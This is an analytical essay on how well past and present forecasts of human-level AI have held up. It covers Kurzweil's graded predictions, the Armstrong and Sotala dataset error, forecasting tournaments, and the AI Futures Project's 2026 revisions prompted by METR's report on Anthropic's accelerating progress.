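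Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. He gave exact years because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge (2010) kept the same range in notes for a talk that year.

He had also named a sign that would count against his forecast, which was hardware progress starting to level off in the early 2000s. He expected this if the brain was far more powerful than most researchers thought. Instead, the price of computing kept falling, but this is weak support for his date because hardware can improve steadily whether or not a singularity follows.

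Forecasters can avoid being wrong by being vague. In 1977 John McCarthy, a co-organizer of the Dartmouth workshop, expected the necessary work to take "five to 500 years". That forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2477, but it is nearly useless for planning. Forecast intervals should therefore be both well calibrated and narrow.

### Why famous failures are a poor sample

Good and Simon expected too much too soon, but they may not be typical of AI researchers. Muehlhauser found that optimism about human-level AI did peak from 1956 to about 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. In one of the best-known quotations, from a 1970 article in *Life*, Marvin Minsky supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains obvious errors about the robot it describes.

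Cautious researchers attracted less attention. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about dates. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years and 32% in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, expected it to take more than 50 years, and that forecast has not yet proved too early.

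Modern collections have a similar problem. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one person conducted in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had assembled the original collection, and a member of that futurist circle had co-founded the institute. Researchers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

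People who volunteer predictions also differ from people who are surveyed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements with surveys of similar groups. About half the surveys gave later dates, and the difference was on the order of a decade. We would expect this if people with surprising opinions are more eager to publish them.

These biases make it hard to use past failures to correct current forecasts. Simon's chess forecast was four times too short, but that is weak grounds for multiplying every current estimate by four. Neither Simon nor his forecast is a random sample of the forecasting of his time, and recent forecasters have often erred in the opposite direction.

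### Ninety-five predictions and a misread spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the most cited study of past AI forecasts. For the study, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if a prediction was a range, and the median expert's date if it came from a group of experts. If a prediction was about machines slightly weaker or stronger than human level, he left the date unchanged.

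The rules involve some arbitrary choices. AI Impacts points out that a person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and one who expects it "within about 100 years" probably do not disagree by fifty years, but taking midpoints could make it seem that they do.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular beliefs about AI predictions. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between predictors' ages and how far away they thought AI was. The second is that people always predict AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to matter but too distant for a failed prediction to embarrass them during their career. The evidence for this belief was stronger, since 34 of the 95 predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

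Sound reasoning can produce forecasts that stay a constant distance away. If a forecaster thinks that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, however long people have been trying, the median wait is twenty years both today and a decade from now. The chance of sixty years without success is then one in eight. AI Impacts points out more generally that some reasonable beliefs about the date look the same after time has passed. The clustering is therefore only weak evidence that forecasters picked a convenient number.

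Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that experts and non-experts had made almost identical predictions. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 fell in the 16-to-25-year range, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the finding.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had a column for predictions based on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument, and this column had exactly 62 entries. Kurzweil and Good appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

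Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation. The next table shows his percentages beside the medians that AI Impacts calculated from a cleaned version of the data containing 65 predictions.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
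| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups clearly differ, though some are tiny: the cleaned data have only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. The table cannot show which group is more accurate, because nearly all the predicted dates are still in the future. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose it as a career, so its researchers may have been optimistic before they entered the field, rather than because of what they learned there.

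Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions had much the same spread of waiting times as the whole collection, and inferred that newer predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three sets of 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year sets and one of the 30-year sets. The 10-year predictions make up half the failures but only a third of the whole collection, even though nobody's method changed. If failed predictions match the whole collection, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

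Predictions from before and after 2000 look alike, but all six from before 1980 gave a time shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Those six came from public statements, and the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were much less optimistic.

Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument still holds after these corrections. Research on expertise suggests that experts do best when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone predicting human-level AI has neither advantage. Their data also include experts whose predictions differ by fifty years, which is hard to reconcile with all of them having good evidence. A wide spread proves that many individuals are wrong, but the combined distribution could still be informative, as AI Impacts notes elsewhere.

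### Kurzweil's predictions, graded by volunteers

Kurzweil's long-range dates cannot be checked yet, but his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also described life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail to grade. Armstrong organized both gradings. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine volunteers from online forums graded the 2009 predictions, each judging up to 172 statements on a five-point scale from true to false. For 2019, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements, and Slashdot reported the results.

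| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | Slightly under a third | 12% |
| Weakly true, undecided or weakly false | About a third | 37% |
| False | About a third | 52% |

Armstrong and colleagues considered the 2009 results surprisingly good for ten-year predictions. They also found that Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate, which made them doubt his later forecasts.

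The percentages measure how often Kurzweil was right, not his calibration, because he gave no probabilities. They also depend on how the graders divided up the book. All the assessors of the 2019 predictions agreed that five statements were false, and all five were about virtual reality or realistic remote presence, so one mistaken belief counted at least five times. An assessor commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil the results* gave an example where the division helped Kurzweil's score. He was wrong that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but earned a "true" for adding that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

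Nobody graded another 1999 forecaster in the same way, so there is no baseline for Kurzweil's score. It is also unclear how the results bear on his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. A reader who had graded earlier predictions thought that Kurzweil expected too much change in hardware and biology but did much better on software, including the wide use of neural networks. Human-level AI depends heavily on software, so his overall score may understate his skill at forecasting it.

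### Near-term milestones and forecasting tournaments

Evaluators can't yet check forecasts of the singularity itself, but they can score forecasts of earlier events. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including AI building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model (adapting an existing model with further training). The researchers' combined date for machines outperforming people at every task will take much longer to check. It was thirteen years earlier than the date from a similar survey in 2022, so at least one of the two dates was badly off.

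A forecasting tournament makes such checks more systematic because the organizers ask many people the same questions, fix the rules for settling each one in advance, and score the probabilities afterwards. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions.

One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The forecasters also underestimated progress on three standard tests of language models.

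| Outcome by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

How much these misses count against the forecasters depends on how far the four outcomes share a cause. If the questions were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four outcomes, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, could explain all four. If the outcomes always happened together, the chances would be those of the Olympiad result alone, about 1 in 12 for the experts and 1 in 43 for the superforecasters. The forecasters were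 too cautious either way, but this is much weaker evidence against them than four separate failures would be.

Newer panels also seem to have been too cautious. The institute's 2025 panel gave a result like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution only a 10% chance by 2027. The 2026 panel gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, which looks too cautious as well. If METR's 80% horizon is now 5.4 hours, which is only an estimate, and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach eight hours in about two months, some three years early.

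Moving every AI date earlier in response would be risky, because most of these questions concern tests with clear answers. They provide less evidence about steps that require physical work or judgement about which research to pursue.

### Testing a model on the past

Backtesting checks a model without waiting for new results. The modeller hides the data after some past date, fits the model to the rest, and compares its forecast with what happened. In METR's record, for example, the horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025. Doubling every seven months, the rate since 2019, gives a forecast of 1.8 hours for November 2026, while doubling every 3.5 months, the rate since 2024, gives 13 hours. METR's later figures imply 5.4 hours, which is three times the first forecast and less than half the second.

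Fisher and Severini describe a similar test of an S-curve. Modis fitted one to internet use in the early 2000s and expected the share of people online to level off at about 72%. The US share is now around 92%. Modis had presented the forecast as notional and acknowledged that new data could change the curve.

Passing a backtest is also easier than predicting the future, because the modeller usually knows what happened. If someone tries twenty useless formulas, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Knowledge of later events may also influence the choice of formula without the modeller noticing. For example, a 2026 forecaster who backtests a model from 2015 knows to measure language models, which hardly anyone in 2015 would have picked as the path to general AI.

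Armstrong and Sotala propose a different check for models with no stated mechanism. They ask whether the model would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently. One of their examples is the economist Robin Hanson's model, which uses the dates of past transformations, such as farming and industry, to predict the next. Farming might have started much later in a different climate, and industry might have grown more slowly if Europe had lacked coal. Those changes would have altered the dates, and therefore the prediction. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does better on this check because it seems to need only a market economy and no major catastrophe.

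This check relies on judgement about what could have happened. It can reveal an unstated assumption in a model, such as that the industrial revolution was bound to come when it did, but it cannot refute the model.

### From near questions to distant ones

All these substitutes help date a singularity only if skill on near-term questions carries over to distant ones, and there is little evidence that it does. Kurzweil's share of clearly true predictions was less than half as large for forecasts twenty years ahead as for those ten years ahead. The superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, yet they gave lower probabilities than the experts did to the AI results of 2025. In the same tournament, the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their views about long-run risks, so scoring the near-term questions could not settle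 who was right about the distant future.

Armstrong and Sotala offer one reason why skill might not transfer. They distinguish "grind", progress through steady work and money, from insight, which requires a new idea. Project managers can often estimate grind quite well, but insights are hard to date. Armstrong and Sotala asked, for example, how anyone could predict when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. AI helped prove it in November 2026. Perhaps AI can turn some insights into grind by trying far more ideas than people could. If so, forecasters' experience of how long insights used to take would become less useful just as the final steps approach.

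Models that diverge later can also make the same near-term predictions, so early success may not distinguish between them. Nine doublings of AI software would take 98 months if the returns parameter r were 0.727 and about 17 months if it were 1.386, but the first doubling would take 4.5 months in both cases. The second would take 5.4 months with the lower value and 3.4 with the higher, a difference that a single delayed model release could obscure.

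## Revising the dates as milestones come early or late

Each milestone that comes early or late gives forecasters a reason to revise the remaining dates in a roadmap. The AI Futures Project has published such revisions since AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. Over the next nineteen months, its dates for automating AI research moved several years later, then several years earlier.

### The dates so far

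| Revision | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland, model | SC | December 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Lifland, overall view | SC | 2030 | – |
| May 2025 | Lifland, corrected model | SC | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 | – |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2032 | Mid-2027 to 2085 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 | – |
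| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | About early 2031 | – |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | About the end of 2028 | – |
| August 2026 | Lifland | SAR | About 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | The whole group | SAR | During 2027 | – |

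Lifland's date for April 2026 is approximate, because the group reported only that it had moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's.

The group expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) later than a superhuman coder (SC) or an automated coder (AC), because a SAR must also match the best people at choosing research directions and interpreting experiments.

In less than three months, the date for SAR moved a year or more earlier for Kokotajlo and about three years earlier for Lifland. Comparing Kokotajlo's August date for AC, November 2027, with the November date for SAR could make his revision look small, because in August he expected SAR about a year after AC.

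### New models and new evidence

The biggest move towards later dates came from a better model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 models had. With median inputs, the old models gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder (SC), and the new one gave 2032. The forecasters now thought AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding. They wrote that these modelling changes had affected their views more than anything they had observed since April.

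The new model's median for AC was late 2030 with Lifland's inputs. Lifland then used judgement to move it to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland had also chosen a later date than the model's in April 2025, and by December thought that this had been right. If the November 2026 forecast is correct, both adjustments were in the wrong direction.

The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), relied more on evidence. It added newly tested models and METR's updated measurements. Kokotajlo shortened the median estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and, impressed by the new model Claude Opus 4.6, cut the 80% time horizon required for AC from three years to one.

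A calculation separates the two changes. The best model in March had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which suggests an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 2.4 hours to a three-year horizon takes 11.3 doublings, and going to a one-year horizon takes 9.7.

| Doubling time | Required 80% horizon | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 62 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 45 |
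| 4 months | 1 year | 39 |

The shorter doubling time, which METR's data supported, brings AC 17 months closer. The lower requirement, which was mainly a judgement about one model, brings it another 6 months closer. The group's full forecasting model is more complicated, but Kokotajlo's median moved by a similar amount, about a year and a half.

In August, Lifland and colleagues switched to extrapolating coding uplift and described their dates as only slightly earlier. They also changed the model to include the time needed to train an AI before a software improvement takes effect, which makes a very fast intelligence explosion less likely.

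By then Lifland's median for AC was January 2030, close to the original median of 2030 for SC. But sixteen months had passed, so the expected wait had shrunk from about five years to less than three and a half.

### Behind the scenario and ahead of it

The group also compared actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario, which describes month by month how AI might develop. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress had been 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. On that estimate, the sixteen months since April 2025 had produced 11 to 14 months of the scenario's progress, so actual progress was about two to five months behind.

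In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had expected it to in roughly April 2027, about five months later. Both this estimate and the August score can be correct, because the score covers average progress since the scenario began, while the estimate concerns the speed-up from AI at one moment. Average progress can be behind the scenario even when the current speed-up is ahead of it.

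The score also combines several quantities that can change at different rates. In an earlier scoring, which put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, uplift was only 17% of the predicted level. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as test scores and data centre construction. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

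The forecasters also had less information in August. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. METR later found that the company's public August risk report had understated how much progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The November estimate therefore partly corrects what outsiders had believed in the summer.

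### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evidence for the November revision came mainly from one investigation. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, with access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that their work amounted to about two and a half full-time jobs and included about fifteen staff interviews.

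METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

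The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

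METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. AI mostly helped human researchers and did little of the work entirely by itself.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes several limits that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during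 the investigation.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls in October, when users of the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

### From a doubled pace to a date for SAR

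The AI Futures Project turned METR's findings into a single number, a 1.7-fold speed-up of AI progress due to AI. The simplest calculation that gives this result is

AI-driven speed-up = 1 + AI's share × (measured pace − 1)

With a pace of 1.9 and a share of 80%, the result is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72.

| Measured pace | If AI caused 50% of the acceleration | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's plausible range) | 1.15 | 1.24 |
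| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 (high end of METR's plausible range) | 2.00 | 2.60 |

At a pace of 1.9, AI's contribution reaches 1.7 only if AI accounts for at least 78% of the acceleration. The figure therefore depends heavily on that share, which is the least certain part of METR's analysis.

For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, people must work much more than 1.7 times as fast. Suppose half of AI progress comes from additional computing power, which researchers do not speed up, and the other half from research whose output grows with the square root of labour. If people work 1.7 times as fast, overall progress is only 1.15 times as fast. To make progress 1.7 times as fast, they would have to work about 5.8 times as fast. Even the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make progress only 2.2 times as fast,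 so that gain is compatible with METR's finding.

In August, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the group's most aggressive, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. After the METR report, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate new dates for SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
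| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point gained on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, which assumes a software intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
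| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The group treats it as the main skill a company would still need from people after AI automated its coding.

The first method gives the earliest date partly because it allows AI to keep increasing the speed-up. When the forecasters also required the simulated futures to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. A higher figure for May means the speed-up grew more slowly over the following six months. The effect is large if the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 grows exponentially, as in the group's uplift model.

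| Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Speed-up in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 months | 35 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | 9.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 months | 3.1 |

Even with an exact figure for November, a forecaster would still need an accurate one for May. The measured index cannot provide it directly, because the index rises with everything that improves Anthropic's models, including changes to which AI contributed nothing.

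The six methods give dates within about a year and a half of one another, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because several of them rely on data from Anthropic and some depend directly on METR's estimate. If Anthropic's index overstates progress, several dates will be too early for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues also tried to find out why events had differed so much from their earlier model's predictions, but reached no firm conclusion.

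The forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65%. METR's report influenced both forecasts more than anything else did.

### How far one report should move a forecast

If Kokotajlo's model was the only source of the 4%, the odds against a 1.7-fold speed-up were 24 to 1. To raise the probability to 50%, the new evidence would have to be 24 times as likely with a real speed-up as without one. If METR had a 60% chance of reporting a figure this high with a real speed-up and a 10% chance without one, the report would be only six times as likely with the speed-up, and the probability would rise from 4% to 20%.

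But a forecaster should also have allowed for the model being wrong. Suppose the forecaster had given that a 50% chance, and would have given the speed-up a 20% chance if the model was wrong. The starting probability of the speed-up would have been 12%, and the same report would raise it to 45%. Someone who distrusted the model at first can therefore reasonably change their mind much more than someone who trusted it.

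Large changes should still be rare. A well-calibrated forecaster who starts at 4% should reach 50% at most 8% of the time. If the forecast reached 50% more often than that, and the event happened in half of those cases, as it should, the event would happen more than 4% of the time. One such jump does not prove that the AI Futures Project was badly calibrated, but several would.

The change should also depend on how much the report adds to what people already knew. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, an earlier Anthropic release, had put the acceleration on the same index at about 1.7. METR got 1.9 by including unreleased models. With an AI share of 80%, the earlier figure already implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.56, so the new data raised it by 0.16. METR mainly added an outside check and its estimate of AI's share.

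Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes a similar criticism. He agrees that dates should move earlier, but thinks many people were making an update they should have made months before. He puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

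Two forecasters can disagree in this way even if they share the same view of how AI works. Suppose both give SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the 1.7-fold speed-up is real, and 15% if it is not. A forecaster who is 50% sure the speed-up is real gets an overall chance of about 43%, while one who is 80% sure gets 59%. The overall chance passes 50% once the forecaster is about 64% sure.

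Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between them, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, said that some of the evidence, taken at face value, implied extreme superintelligence within a year, but called for far more and better concrete evidence.

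Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up could help other companies go faster. This is a plausible reason for secrecy, but the public must then rely on METR's judgement for the number that matters most to the forecast.

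Some critics also question METR's independence, because it needs the company's permission to do such work. METR takes no payment from AI companies. It disclosed that one of the report's co-authors had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and it now requires anyone in that position to withdraw.

Evidence from a second company points to a smaller acceleration. In its November report, OpenAI tracked its own models on a version of the same index. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives their rate as 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 1.17 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024.

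The two companies' results are not directly comparable. METR compared Anthropic with the company's own past, starting in March 2024, while the OpenAI comparison uses Epoch AI's later period for leading models generally. That period is a higher baseline because it includes much of the rapid progress that followed the introduction of reasoning models. OpenAI's result still makes it riskier to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

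In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power for three months to keep their best AI agents. Respondents also said that people had supplied most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models. These answers fit AI that greatly speeds up carrying out research better than AI that is about to take over choosing what to research.

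Sceptics of a runaway explosion accept much of this progress but doubt that it will keep accelerating. Mother Jones notes that recent gains came with enormous increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. The METR report does not refute Naam's argument that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

A forecast of AI progress can affect that progress by changing how much people spend on AI or how strictly governments regulate it. In Solomonoff's 1985 growth model, a larger yearly budget brought the infinity point closer.

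The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. In August, its forecasters clarified that their dates assumed development as fast as technically feasible, and their November date for SAR assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A slowdown could only delay SAR, so if the forecasters think one is at all likely, these medians are earlier than the dates they expect.

Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The forecaster would then think SAR is more likely than not to arrive in 2027 if there is no slowdown, but not overall. Part of the gap between Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project could come from this difference between conditional and overall forecasts.

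The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow down, and cites its early date for SAR as a reason. If companies do so and SAR has not arrived by the end of 2027, the forecast will not have been tested. A critic could suspect that the condition was an excuse, so the forecasters need to say in advance how large a slowdown would count as "substantial".

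In one small example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. In December the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every seventeen days of delay.

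Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, and other companies can still train their models. Suppose the six-week delay sets Anthropic back one week in its progress towards a dangerous capability, and Anthropic would have been the first to reach it in a third of possible futures. The delay then postpones the first arrival by at most seven days in those futures and not at all in the others, an average of no more than 2.3 days. If a rival was only three days behind Anthropic, the delay would postpone the first arrival by at most three days.

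Coordination matters because, by the same calculation, if every leading company lost a week of progress, the first arrival would come a full week later, whoever was ahead. In September, Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A delay of 2 to 3 days is too small to affect a forecast that SAR will arrive sometime in 2027, but an industry-wide pause of several months could move its arrival into 2028.
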